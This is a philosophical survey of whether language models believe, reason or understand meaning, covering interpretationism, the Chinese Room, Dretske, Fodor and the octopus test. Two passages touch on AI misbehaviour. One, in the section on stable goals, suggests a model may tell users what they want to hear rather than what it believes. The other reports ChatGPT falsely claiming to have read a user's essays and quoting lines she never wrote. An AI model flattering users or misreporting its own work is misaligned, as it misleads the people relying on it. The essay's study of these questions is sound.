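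Donald Davidson found a similar circle in language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his remark that someone who interprets a speaker from scratch "must somehow deliver simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning". Suppose a stranger says "gavro" whenever it rains. If we assume he can tell when it is raining, we will take the word to mean rain. But if he might believe anything, he might mean sunshine and be wrong about the weather every time. Davidson's interpreter therefore has to assume that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, and can identify his mistakes only given that assumption.

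Perhaps we have to assume that a stranger is rational in order to discover his beliefs, even though he would have beliefs if he weren't rational. Davidson rejected this possibility, holding that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about a speaker's beliefs. A representationalist will disagree, because on that view a person's internal states could be beliefs even if his reasoning were too chaotic for anyone to interpret.

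### Acting because of a reason

Behaviour can fit a reason without happening because of it. Suppose forecasters predict heavy snow from five o'clock, and a commuter leaves the office at four. The forecast was a good reason to leave early, but if she leaves at four every day and had not seen the forecast, she did not leave for that reason.

To tell the difference, we can remove or reverse the reason and see whether the behaviour changes. Dennett uses a test of this kind against B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who wanted to explain behaviour as trained responses to stimuli. In his example, a mouse has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If the mouse has learned only a series of movements, it will take four steps and jab its nose into the air when we move the bar an inch further away. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step instead.

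An agent acts on what it takes the facts to be, so changing the facts isn't enough. Dennett imagines training a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then showing him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. We should expect him to press the button under the line that looks longer. Likewise, if the shop closes without the woman knowing, she will still set out for milk. To find out whether her reason for going was that the shop was open, we have to tell her that it has closed.

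We can run the same test on an AI agent that books travel. Suppose a user in London asks it to get her to Edinburgh and adds that she gets sick on planes. The agent books a train. We then start again from the beginning with one sentence changed:

| What the user adds | What the agent books if her sickness was its reason |
| --- | --- |
| "I get sick on planes." | A train |
| Nothing | Whatever is best on other grounds, such as price |
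| "I get sick on trains." | A flight |
| "My brother, who isn't coming, gets sick on planes." | The same as when she adds nothing |

The last row catches an agent that avoids flights whenever the words "sick" and "planes" occur together.

Even this test can mislead. If the train is also cheaper, the agent may book it even when the user doesn't mention her sickness, although the sickness was its reason the first time. Reversing the reason is then more informative than removing it. Behaviour can also depend on a reason without being done for that reason. Suppose a man wants to interrupt a dull speech and thinks of dropping his glass, and the thought makes his hands shake so much that he drops it. He wouldn't have dropped it without the desire to interrupt, but he dropped it by accident. So if changing a reason changes what a system does, that is good evidence that the system acted for the reason,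 but it isn't what acting for a reason means.

### Thermostats and lookup tables

A thermostat passes the counterfactual test, because it switches the heating off when we warm the room and on when we cool it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the similar case of a thermometer, which might have beliefs according to some forms of interpretationism. They say interpretationists such as Dennett reply that attributing beliefs to a thing must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat doesn't meet this standard, because the rule "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts everything it does, and doesn't lead us to expect it to do anything else about the cold.

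This reply raises the question of who is doing the predicting. Dennett accepted in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to predict it. The chess computer might then not count as an intentional system for an opponent who could follow its whole program in her head. That is hard to accept for people, whose beliefs would not disappear if neuroscientists learned to predict their every movement. An interpretationist can answer that these neuroscientists would still miss a pattern. For example, a woman can get milk by walking to the shop, phoning a neighbour or ordering online. These movements have little in common physically, but they all make sense if she wants milk.

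Dennett also holds that belief comes in degrees. A duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, even if it is not its mother. We may say the duckling "believes" the thing is its mother, but we keep the quotation marks because the duckling's behaviour adapts so little.

Ned Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a table, is a harder case for interpretationists. It would pass the travel test, because the table has one entry for a user who gets sick on planes and another for a user who gets sick on trains. It would also pass any other test we could put to it in words. But it does no reasoning, because whoever filled in the table did all of it in advance.

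Interpretationists have at least three replies:

- They can accept that the machine has beliefs. This is consistent, but it means that how a system arrives at its behaviour makes no difference to whether it believes anything.
- They can add a condition to the biconditional, for example that the system must work out its replies instead of storing them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some interpretationists do require further background conditions. A condition on the system's insides is a step towards the representational view.
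- They can point out that nobody could build the machine. A table of every possible 100-word exchange in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Because the table would be too large to build, flexible conversation is excellent evidence of reasoning in any system we could actually meet. But the biconditional covers every possible system, so this reply supports interpretation only as a test for beliefs, not as a theory of what they are.

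Sceptics also make the milder objection that language models store answers from training and extend them to new questions with shallow rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein reply with two experiments on small networks. One network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. At first it scored 100% on the sums in its training data but did badly on others, as if it had memorised the answers. After 10,000 passes through the data it did well on new sums too, because it had learned a general method. The other network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The experimenters left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of its training data, and it later played those games as well as the rest. These experiments show that a network can learn more than a table of answers, but not whether a chatbot reasoned its way to any particular answer.

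### Human irrationality

A standard of rationality that a thermostat can meet may be too low, but if having beliefs required freedom from reasoning errors, nobody would have any. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses two errors that people make. In the Moses illusion, people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge that two things together are more probable than one of them alone.

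Dennett agrees that no actual system is perfectly rational, but he refuses to make the theory allow a set number of errors. Suppose that the poor chess players in some population make three illegal moves per game on average, and nobody notices. We would say that they are playing chess and breaking its rules, not that they are playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. In the same way, people who believe contradictions fail to meet the standard for belief, and we should not lower the standard to fit them.

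The comparison explains why a believer's mistakes are still mistakes, but it doesn't set the number of mistakes at which we should stop calling a system a believer, and Dennett doubts that anything could. As a system makes more mistakes, our predictions from the intentional stance get worse, until we give up on it and predict from the system's design instead. The test therefore has no pass mark, and two people could agree about everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it is rational enough.

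### The argument that ChatGPT does not think

An interpretationist who credits language models with beliefs needs two premises. One is the biconditional, and the other is that treating models as rational explains and predicts their behaviour well enough. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, accept something close to the "only if" half of the biconditional, that thinkers are by their nature rational. They reject the premise about models. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out their argument as follows:

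1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

The conclusion follows because, if a model thought, it would have to be both rational and not rational. "Rational" here means usually making correct inferences, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

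The second premise depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. Suppose ChatGPT tells a user that the sky is blue. Stoljar and Zhang hold that any belief it started from would be about patterns in words, for example that "blue" often follows "the sky is". Moving from that belief to one about the sky would confuse words with things. They concede that ChatGPT's conclusion might also be about words, but then it would be reasoning correctly only about words.

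There are two ways to resist this. First, a belief about words can support a belief about the sky, because people would rarely write that the sky is blue if it were green. Second, the starting belief might itself be about the sky, if Goldstein and Levinstein are right that models have internal states that represent the world.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise because a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who finds one in a pupil's homework concludes that the pupil reasoned badly, not that she didn't reason. They argue that this holds on very different theories of inference. On one theory, an inference can be a judgement that the present case resembles earlier ones. Some lions, for example, have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who attacks after misjudging the depth of the sand has still made an inference.

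Stoljar and Zhang can accept both examples because their premise is only about most cases. They have in mind a supposed thinker whose beliefs *never* support one another, and a follower of Davidson would ask what could make its transitions between beliefs inferences at all. Gottlieb and colleagues can answer with another theory they discuss, on which a transition is an inference if a formal rule built into the mind produces it. The rule can be bad, such as one that leads from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained". A mind with only bad rules would still reason, but always badly. So whether the first premise is true depends on whether something inside a mind can make a transition an inference, or whether only the transition's place in a mostly rational whole can do so.

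Gottlieb and colleagues, however, don't think that models reason. They suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate, as when the thought of Paris brings up the thought of France. They call a link an association if reasons cannot break it. For example, if someone vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, its smell will keep making her feel sick even after she learns that poison on the fish was the cause. Repeatedly smelling the dish without getting sick (extinction) can weaken the link, as can pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning).

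They argue that developers change models in just these two ways. Further pretraining is a form of extinction. For example, a model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until enough other text has weakened the link. Training on human ratings is a form of counterconditioning, because low scores discourage the responses that received them.

Conversation fits this account less well. Gottlieb and colleagues call it especially tricky to classify, but they deny that it changes a model by giving it reasons. Yet the travel agent switches to trains after the user mentions just once that she gets sick on planes, with no repetition or reward. The model's weights stay fixed, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that it can still adapt to what it reads. A defender of association could say that the user's sentence only triggers links formed in training.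 That becomes harder to believe as the model responds correctly to more unusual reasons.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a system that predicts the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities, which someone could exploit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. By its own estimates, it should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it will spend £1.10 on tickets that are certain to pay out £1 in total. Goldstein argues that its preferences will also be circular, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. But people aren't ideally rational either. Incoherence counts against a model having beliefs only if there is enough of it to make our predictions of the model's behaviour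 unreliable, and experiments have to determine how much there is.

### Stable goals

The premise that treating models as rational works well is most plausible for models that engineers have built into agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each run by a program built around GPT-3.5. The program records what a character observes and has the model plan each day. One character started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would unify these conversations or explain why the party took shape. They conclude that all viable interpretationist theories imply that such agents have beliefs and desires.

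Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models behave consistently enough for goals to explain what they do. Some of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 made higher offers after playing the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change. ChatGPT-4 did ask for less as the responder after playing the proposer. This suggests some grasp of the other player's position, but the changes alone don't show the models' reasons, if they had any.

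Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a job into steps, write code across several files, run tests, and revise the plan when something fails. A failed test is a reason to change the code, and the agent changes it. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and training may produce competing tendencies instead of one coherent set of desires.

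The first two complications seem weak. An employee who works towards her employer's goals still has beliefs and desires, and so does a person with amnesia. The characters in Smallville also kept their memories from one day to the next. The third complication is more serious, because if a small change in the prompt can switch an agent from one tendency to another, no single set of goals explains its behaviour.

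Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals, which again risks excusing any inconsistency. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied answers, and that the model sometimes says what it does not believe. We could test the second reply by asking the same question while changing what the user would like to hear. If the answers followed the user's wishes across many topics, we would be justified in using the supposed goal to explain them. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the premise open and call for more research on how stable models are.

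### Whether interpretation ascribes too much

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita criticises the "if" half of the biconditional. He argues that a story about beliefs and desires can fit a system's behaviour and still be false. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but it doesn't want anything. DeVita holds that words such as "believe" and "know" normally refer to states of minds and brains, so people who apply them to language models will wrongly suppose that models have the same kinds of states. He adds that our ability to read minds evolved for dealing with creatures like ourselves, and that a chatbot can trigger it by mistake.

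DeVita would replace this vocabulary with "cognitive graphs". The graph for the counterpart of knowledge shows a query, the stored information that the model draws on, and a single answer. The graph for the counterpart of belief adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and the one for the counterpart of desire adds a ranking of possible answers relative to a goal. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs were meant to avoid the same confusion, but DeVita finds them hollow and worries that they could miss any states unique to AI systems.

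An interpretationist can say of the vacuum cleaner, as of the thermostat, that its design explains its behavior at least as well as beliefs and desires would. The deeper disagreement is over whether belief requires anything like a brain, and on this question DeVita assumes much of what he needs to prove. If creatures on a distant planet had no neurons, but we could make sense of them only by attributing beliefs and desires to them, it would be arbitrary to deny them beliefs because of their chemistry. The risk that people will misunderstand a word is a reason to explain it carefully, but it isn't evidence that the word is false of a model. The graphs wouldn't distinguish a reasoner from Block's machine, since the machine also takes a query, consults stored information and returns an answer.

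### Debunking explanations

Some sceptics grant that models often behave as if they had beliefs, but explain this behaviour by something other than beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues examine two such strategies.

Sceptics take a model's failure on a slightly altered problem as evidence that it has memorised answers. A tutor should likewise suspect memorisation if her pupil does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says that the injured boy is "my son". Models correctly answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but they have also given this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this mistake resembles the Moses illusion, in which people say that Moses took two of each animal on the ark, although they know it was Noah. The illusion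 doesn't show that people can't reason. A failure can also have a cause unrelated to reasoning. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters.

The other strategy starts from how models work or how developers trained them. If a model only predicts the next token, the sceptic says, we don't need beliefs to explain what it does. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, this argument requires two premises, both of which they question: that the mechanical explanation competes with the one in terms of beliefs, and that it is the better of the two. Explaining a woman's walk to the shop in terms of neurons doesn't obviously rule out that she went because she wanted milk. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself involve logical reasoning.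 And "it multiplies matrices" is true whatever a model does, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will do next.

These replies remove an objection to treating models as rational, but they don't show that doing so works well. Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that our ordinary practice of crediting chatbots with beliefs and desires gives us some reason to think they have them, unless there is contrary evidence. They also accept that the two kinds of explanation sometimes compete. Training text contains many descriptions of conscious experience, which plausibly explains how a model can produce such descriptions without having any experiences.

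The same problem affects the reasons models give for their actions. People often write sentences like "I booked the train because you get sick on planes", so a model could produce one even if the user's sickness had made no difference to the booking. To find out whether it did, we would have to change what the user says about her sickness and see whether the booking changes.

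## Philosophical argument: sensitivity to meaning rather than form

A sentence gives someone a reason through its meaning. A woman who wants milk should set out at the same time whether her neighbour says "The shop closes at noon" or "They shut at twelve". If he says "The shop opens at noon", she should wait, although only one word has changed. Her response depends on the sentence's meaning, not its form. Form is everything about a sentence that one could detect without understanding it, such as the letters, their order and how often one word follows another. Some philosophers hold that a computer program can respond only to form. If they are right, and if understanding requires more than responding to form, no chatbot's answers could show that it understands, however good they were.

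### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument for this conclusion is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He directed it at programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although that is not in the story.

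Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes. The people outside call one batch "a story" and another "questions", and they call what he hands back "answers", but he knows none of this. In time his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. The argument then runs:

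1. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran the right program would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the right program.
3. The man in the room does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument does not depend on the details of the program, so it also covers language models, whose calculations a patient person could do by hand. Searle argues that a program's symbols "have only a syntax but no semantics", and that any meaning they seem to have is in the minds of programmers and users. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that think, and he leaves open whether some other chemistry could do the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target is functionalism, the view that mental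 states are defined by their causal roles and not by the material that plays those roles.

Searle later gave a shorter version without the room, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as his "derivation from axioms". He argued that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form is not enough for content, so programs are not enough for minds. The room is meant to support the third premise, which not everyone accepts. Rapaport (2017), in *Semantics as Syntax*, treats semantics as an interpretation over syntax that reduces entirely to syntax.

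### The systems and robot replies

Proponents of the systems reply reject premise 1. They say that the man is only one part of the system that runs the program, along with the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system does the understanding. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's opponents may say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

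Having the man memorise the rules does not settle whether anything understands Chinese, because something can be true of a process in his head without being true of him. He could memorise rules for shuffling numbers that, unknown to him, encode a chess program. The process would find checkmates that he knew nothing about. An interpretationist would add that we have to attribute one set of beliefs to predict the man's answers in English and another to predict his answers in Chinese, but none to predict what his stomach does. Searle would say that this begs the question, since he denies that the right answers are enough for understanding. He is entitled to deny it, but then his argument that nothing in the room understands rests on premise 3 alone, which is only about the man.

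Our intuitions about the room may also be unreliable because of the amount of computation involved. To run Llama 3 70B by hand, the man would need about 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token, two for each weight. At one per second without a break, he would take more than 4,400 years to produce a token. The scale of this process does not show that it understands anything, but it is far beyond what we imagine when we picture a man leafing through a rule book.

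In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle first observes that adding causal relations with the world to the program concedes his main point. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of his Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the man would learn Chinese there, but a weaker one to someone who holds that the robot's states are about things because of their causes. Those causal links exist even if the man doesn't know of them, just as a cell in the visual system functions without knowing what is in front of the eyes.

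### Syntactic and semantic engines

A neuron fires because of electrical and chemical changes at its surface, whatever those changes mean. Similarly, in Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's words have a meaning, but they shatter a glass because of their pitch and volume. Jerry Fodor held a similar principle about minds, that "mental processes have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of mental representations (quoted in Devitt 1991, *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*). If responding to form excluded responding to meaning, even the woman would not respond to the meaning of "The shop closes at noon", because the sentence reaches her as pressure waves in the air.

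Searle's partial answer is that the brain produces understanding through its causal powers, which a program lacks. In his example, a man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes to copy the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. But chemical reactions don't respond to meanings any more than valves do, and Searle doesn't explain how a brain cell could be sensitive to what a sentence means.

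Dennett accepts that a "semantic engine", a physical thing that responds directly to meaning, is impossible, but he holds that a "syntactic engine", which responds to form, can approximate one. For example, engineers build a calculator so that the voltages for 7 and 5 lead to the voltages for 12, and its circuits need no access to numbers. Haugeland put the principle as a slogan in *Semantic engines* (1981): "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." Evolution shaped brains to work in a similar way. Dennett recalls in his *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010) that he first published the idea in 1969. He argued that a brain cannot always do what the meaning of its states calls for, but that evolution can produce one that does so "with high reliability".

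On Dennett's account, a language model that responds to form can still be sensitive to meaning. How sensitive it is depends on how closely its responses to form follow meaning, and over how wide a range. One problem with this account is that the calculator would print the same digits whatever its voltages stood for, and it seems that the brain would likewise move the woman's legs whatever its states meant. If so, the content of her belief does not help explain why she walked to the shop.

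### Dretske on learning

Dretske (1988), in *Explaining Behavior*, tried to show that meaning helps cause behaviour. He distinguished a triggering cause, which makes something happen now, from a structuring cause, which explains why the trigger has this effect and not another. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ringing. The structuring cause is the electrician's work, which explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light.

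Learning can be a structuring cause. Take a jay that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits:

1. A state of the jay's brain occurs when a monarch is in view, and so indicates monarchs.
2. Before the meal, this state does not stop the jay from pecking.
3. After the meal, learning connects the state to avoidance.
4. Learning makes this connection because the state indicates monarchs. If it had indicated a harmless butterfly instead, the jay would not have been sick and the connection would not have formed.

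On each later occasion, only the state's physical properties affect the jay's muscles, but what the state indicates explains why it now controls them. The state also acquires the function of indicating monarchs, so it can be wrong when the jay meets a harmless lookalike. Dretske did not extend the account to instincts. Natural selection may explain why there are moths that dive at the call of a bat, but it does not rewire any particular moth because of what that moth's own states indicated.

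If an exact copy of the jay formed by chance, it would avoid monarchs too, although it had never learned anything. Dretske would have to say that what the brain state indicates explains the original jay's behavior but not the copy's. Many people find this hard to accept because the two birds are now exactly alike. This difference in history matters less for language models, since every model we could want to test has been trained.

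### Whether gradient training meets the condition

Suppose that a unit in a network has an activation a of 1 when a passage mentions rain and 0 when it doesn't. The weight w connects this unit to the output for the word "umbrella". The network gives that word the probability p, and y is 1 if the word does come next and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest case, gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes the weight by

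Δw = η(y − p)a

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the weight rises by 0.08 each time "umbrella" follows a mention of rain and falls by 0.02 each time it doesn't. If "umbrella" follows half the time, the average change is 0.5 × 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.02 = +0.03, and the connection grows. If it follows only a fifth of the time, the rises and falls cancel out. So the unit gains control of the output because its activity goes together with the word, which has the shape of Dretske's condition.

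It is less clear whether the unit indicates rain or only passages that mention rain. If people had written the same texts in a world without rain, training would have produced the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine English*, a language with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on the same strings in English* would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs, so they conclude that models are sensitive only to stand-ins for meaning.

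A version of this argument also applies to the jay. If something other than butterflies had sent the jay's brain the same signals, its brain would have formed the same connections. Dretske can reply that content depends on what the signals were actually correlated with, and that texts about rain are correlated with rain to some extent, since many of their writers had observed the weather. But this correlation is weaker than the one between the jay's signals and butterflies. Novels describe rain that never fell, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting a false sentence as much as a true one. The jay, by contrast, got feedback from the butterfly itself, through its poison. Training on results comes closer to this. If developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, a state that indicates a bug can come to control the model's output because there is a bug.

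An instance's own weights never change, which raises the question of who did the learning. We could compare the instance to an adult who uses what she learned as a child, and then it meets Dretske's condition if the model did. Or we could compare it to the moth, which inherits its wiring. The first comparison fits better if the agent is the model or a model-persona, and the second if it is a virtual instance.

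### Crumpled shirts and complaints

Fodor proposed a criterion based on what a system responds to, not how it learned to respond. His 1986 paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" answered critics who said that if he credited people with mental representations, he would have no good reason to deny them to paper clips. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, explains that Fodor distinguished creatures that respond selectively only to nomic properties, which figure in laws of nature, from creatures that also respond selectively to nonnomic ones. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can respond to light, and laws can relate the intensity of light to its movements. People can also respond to something's being a crumpled shirt. That property figures in no law of nature, and crumpled shirts come in any colour and cloth and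 reflect light in countless ways. On Fodor's view, a nonnomic property like this can affect what someone does only if she represents the thing as having it.

Suppose a network classifies a shop's emails as complaints or not complaints. Being a complaint is also a property that appears in no law of nature. If the network flags "I want my money back" and "Third broken kettle this year. Wonderful", but not "My sister never complains about refunds", it seems to meet Fodor's criterion, although few people would say that it has beliefs about unhappy customers.

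Whether a system meets the criterion depends on how we may describe what it responds to. We could say that the classifier responds to patterns of electrical charge, which obey laws, but we could also say that a person looking at a shirt responds to patterns of light. If we may always redescribe the stimulus in lawful terms, nobody meets the criterion, and if we never may, even a vending machine meets it, because no law of nature determines which metal discs are legal tender. We can't solve this by requiring a nonnomic response to go through a representation, because we wanted to use the criterion to find out which systems have representations. Silvers judges that counterexamples leave Fodor's arguments inconclusive.

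The vending machine does suggest a practical method, however. It accepts a worthless disc of the right size and weight but rejects a genuine coin that is badly bent, so it responds to size and weight. We learn this by varying those properties separately from whether the coin is genuine, and we can test an AI system the same way by varying form and meaning separately.

### A two-sided test

A system that is sensitive to meaning should respond in the same way when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and should respond differently when a small edit alters the meaning. Suppose that we give a system one of four sentences, each time in a new conversation, and ask who has the car now. The table shows the right answers and those of two very simple programs:

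| Sentence | Right answer | Program that always answers "Bob" | Program that gives the last name in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann sold the car to Bob. | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Bob bought the car from Ann. | Bob | Bob | Ann |
| Bob sold the car to Ann. | Ann | Bob | Ann |
| Ann bought the car from Bob. | Ann | Bob | Bob |

We check that rewording leaves the answer unchanged by comparing the first sentence with the second, and the third with the fourth. We check that a change of meaning changes the answer by comparing the first sentence with the third, and the second with the fourth, where the names have swapped places. The program that always answers "Bob" passes the first check perfectly because it ignores the sentence, but it fails the second. The program that gives the last name fails the first check but passes the second perfectly, even though it is wrong about half the sentences.

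Passing both halves on four sentences is still not much evidence, because a program could get everything right by giving the name that appears last when the verb is "sold" and the name that appears first when it is "bought". The program would fail on "Ann nearly sold the car to Bob", but a programmer could fix that too, as with the search for the missing lease.

The first half can also be unfair, because wording sometimes carries information. If a customer stops being polite halfway through an email, a reader who notices has understood the email better. A changed answer counts as a failure only when the question depends solely on the content that the two wordings share.

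Adding new sentences to this test doesn't remove the limit that English* reveals, because every change to the meaning is also a change to the form. A model that had learned from English* would give the same answers, and speakers of English* would mark them correct. The test can show that a system's responses to form closely match differences in meaning, which is what Dennett asks for, but it can't show what makes the system's states about cars.

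### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. They define meaning as a relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B replies to A. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

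The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can praise the idea, as B might have done, but it cannot build the catapult or work out what would go wrong with it. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot give her useful advice.

The story combines a claim of principle with a prediction that a system with only text to learn from will fail when a situation is new enough. The prediction is plausible for the octopus, which has heard only two people chatting. But a language model is trained on what many people wrote about bears, sticks and fights with animals, and current chatbots readily give advice on all of them. The story therefore gives little evidence about how much a system can learn from a much larger body of text.

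Bender and Koller claim that, in principle, even an octopus that gave excellent advice would not know what its words meant, because it had never connected them with anything outside the cable. Most people have also learned much of what they know about bears from words and pictures, but they have seen other animals and held a stick. A defender of Bender and Koller can say that words teach us about bears only because we can relate some words to things directly. Whether a system could understand words without any such direct connection is a question about grounding, which is what connects words or inner states to the things they are about.

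### Whether chatbot output means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is that literal meaning requires intentions, and their argument doesn't depend on whether a model has ever encountered a bear. To support the premise, they describe Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window. Everyone else can see what it is, but she takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention made "bat" refer to the animal, even though her sentence would have been true if the word had referred to a cricket bat. They argue that the same holds for all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and something about the speaker must determine which one she is using. The intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the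 animal leads her to say "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is that language models lack such intentions. They argue for it partly on the grounds that a tokeniser gives "bat" the same number whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so the distinction is missing from what the network processes. This argument is weak because later layers compute a representation that depends on the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training pushes the representation of "racket" one way when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way when "din" and "banging" are. They cite strong evidence that models encode fine-grained word senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still appeal to English*, since a network could separate two uses of "racket" without either use being about anything.

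Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whoever or whatever produces it has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give up the third and credit ChatGPT with beliefs, desires and intentions. Stone and Stojnić give up the second, and their main evidence comes from human mistakes. A trivia contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has said something false and loses the point, because the word meant rats even though she did not intend to use it. A doctor who accidentally sends a nurse the text "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child, has still told the nurse not to forget the test. Stone and Stojnić also hold that the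 invented name "Marion Starlight" would refer to Robespierre even if a confused speaker had meant someone else.

On one account, a word's identity depends on the mechanism that selected it and on the history linking it to earlier uses, while its meaning comes from the conventions of the language. A chatbot can therefore produce real sentences, just as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules. Rules of language also determine some of what others attribute to speakers' intentions. For example, in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", readers take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if they know that the speaker meant Thatcher.

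The contestant and the doctor were both trying to say something in English, so their slips show that a particular word can mean something its speaker did not intend, but not that words could have meaning if their producer had no intentions at all. Some sentences also have several acceptable readings. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may have poked either man, depending on whether she was reacting to Phil or joining in. If a chatbot with no intentions outputs this sentence, only its processing or the surrounding text could determine which reading is right, and sometimes neither may do so.

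Stone and Stojnić make a stronger argument when they say that critics of chatbots need the output to have meaning. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays. It said it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had not written. To call that answer false, we have to suppose that it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that we only pretend it does. They compare the output to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence, to which a passer-by gives an "ersatz" meaning. But a chatbot's output, unlike the ant's trail, depends in detail on how English speakers use their words.

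Jumbly Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024). He argues that we should judge a language model's output by theories of what gives words meaning, not by theories of what gives thoughts content. In Gareth Evans's theory, people who know a name's bearer produce the practice of using the name, and others are merely consumers of that practice. A consumer who has only read the name "Peano" can still use it to refer to Peano. In Ruth Millikan's theory, a word's meaning comes from the function for which speakers keep reproducing it. On both theories, a new user can rely on a language that already exists, and Grindrod argues that a language model can too.

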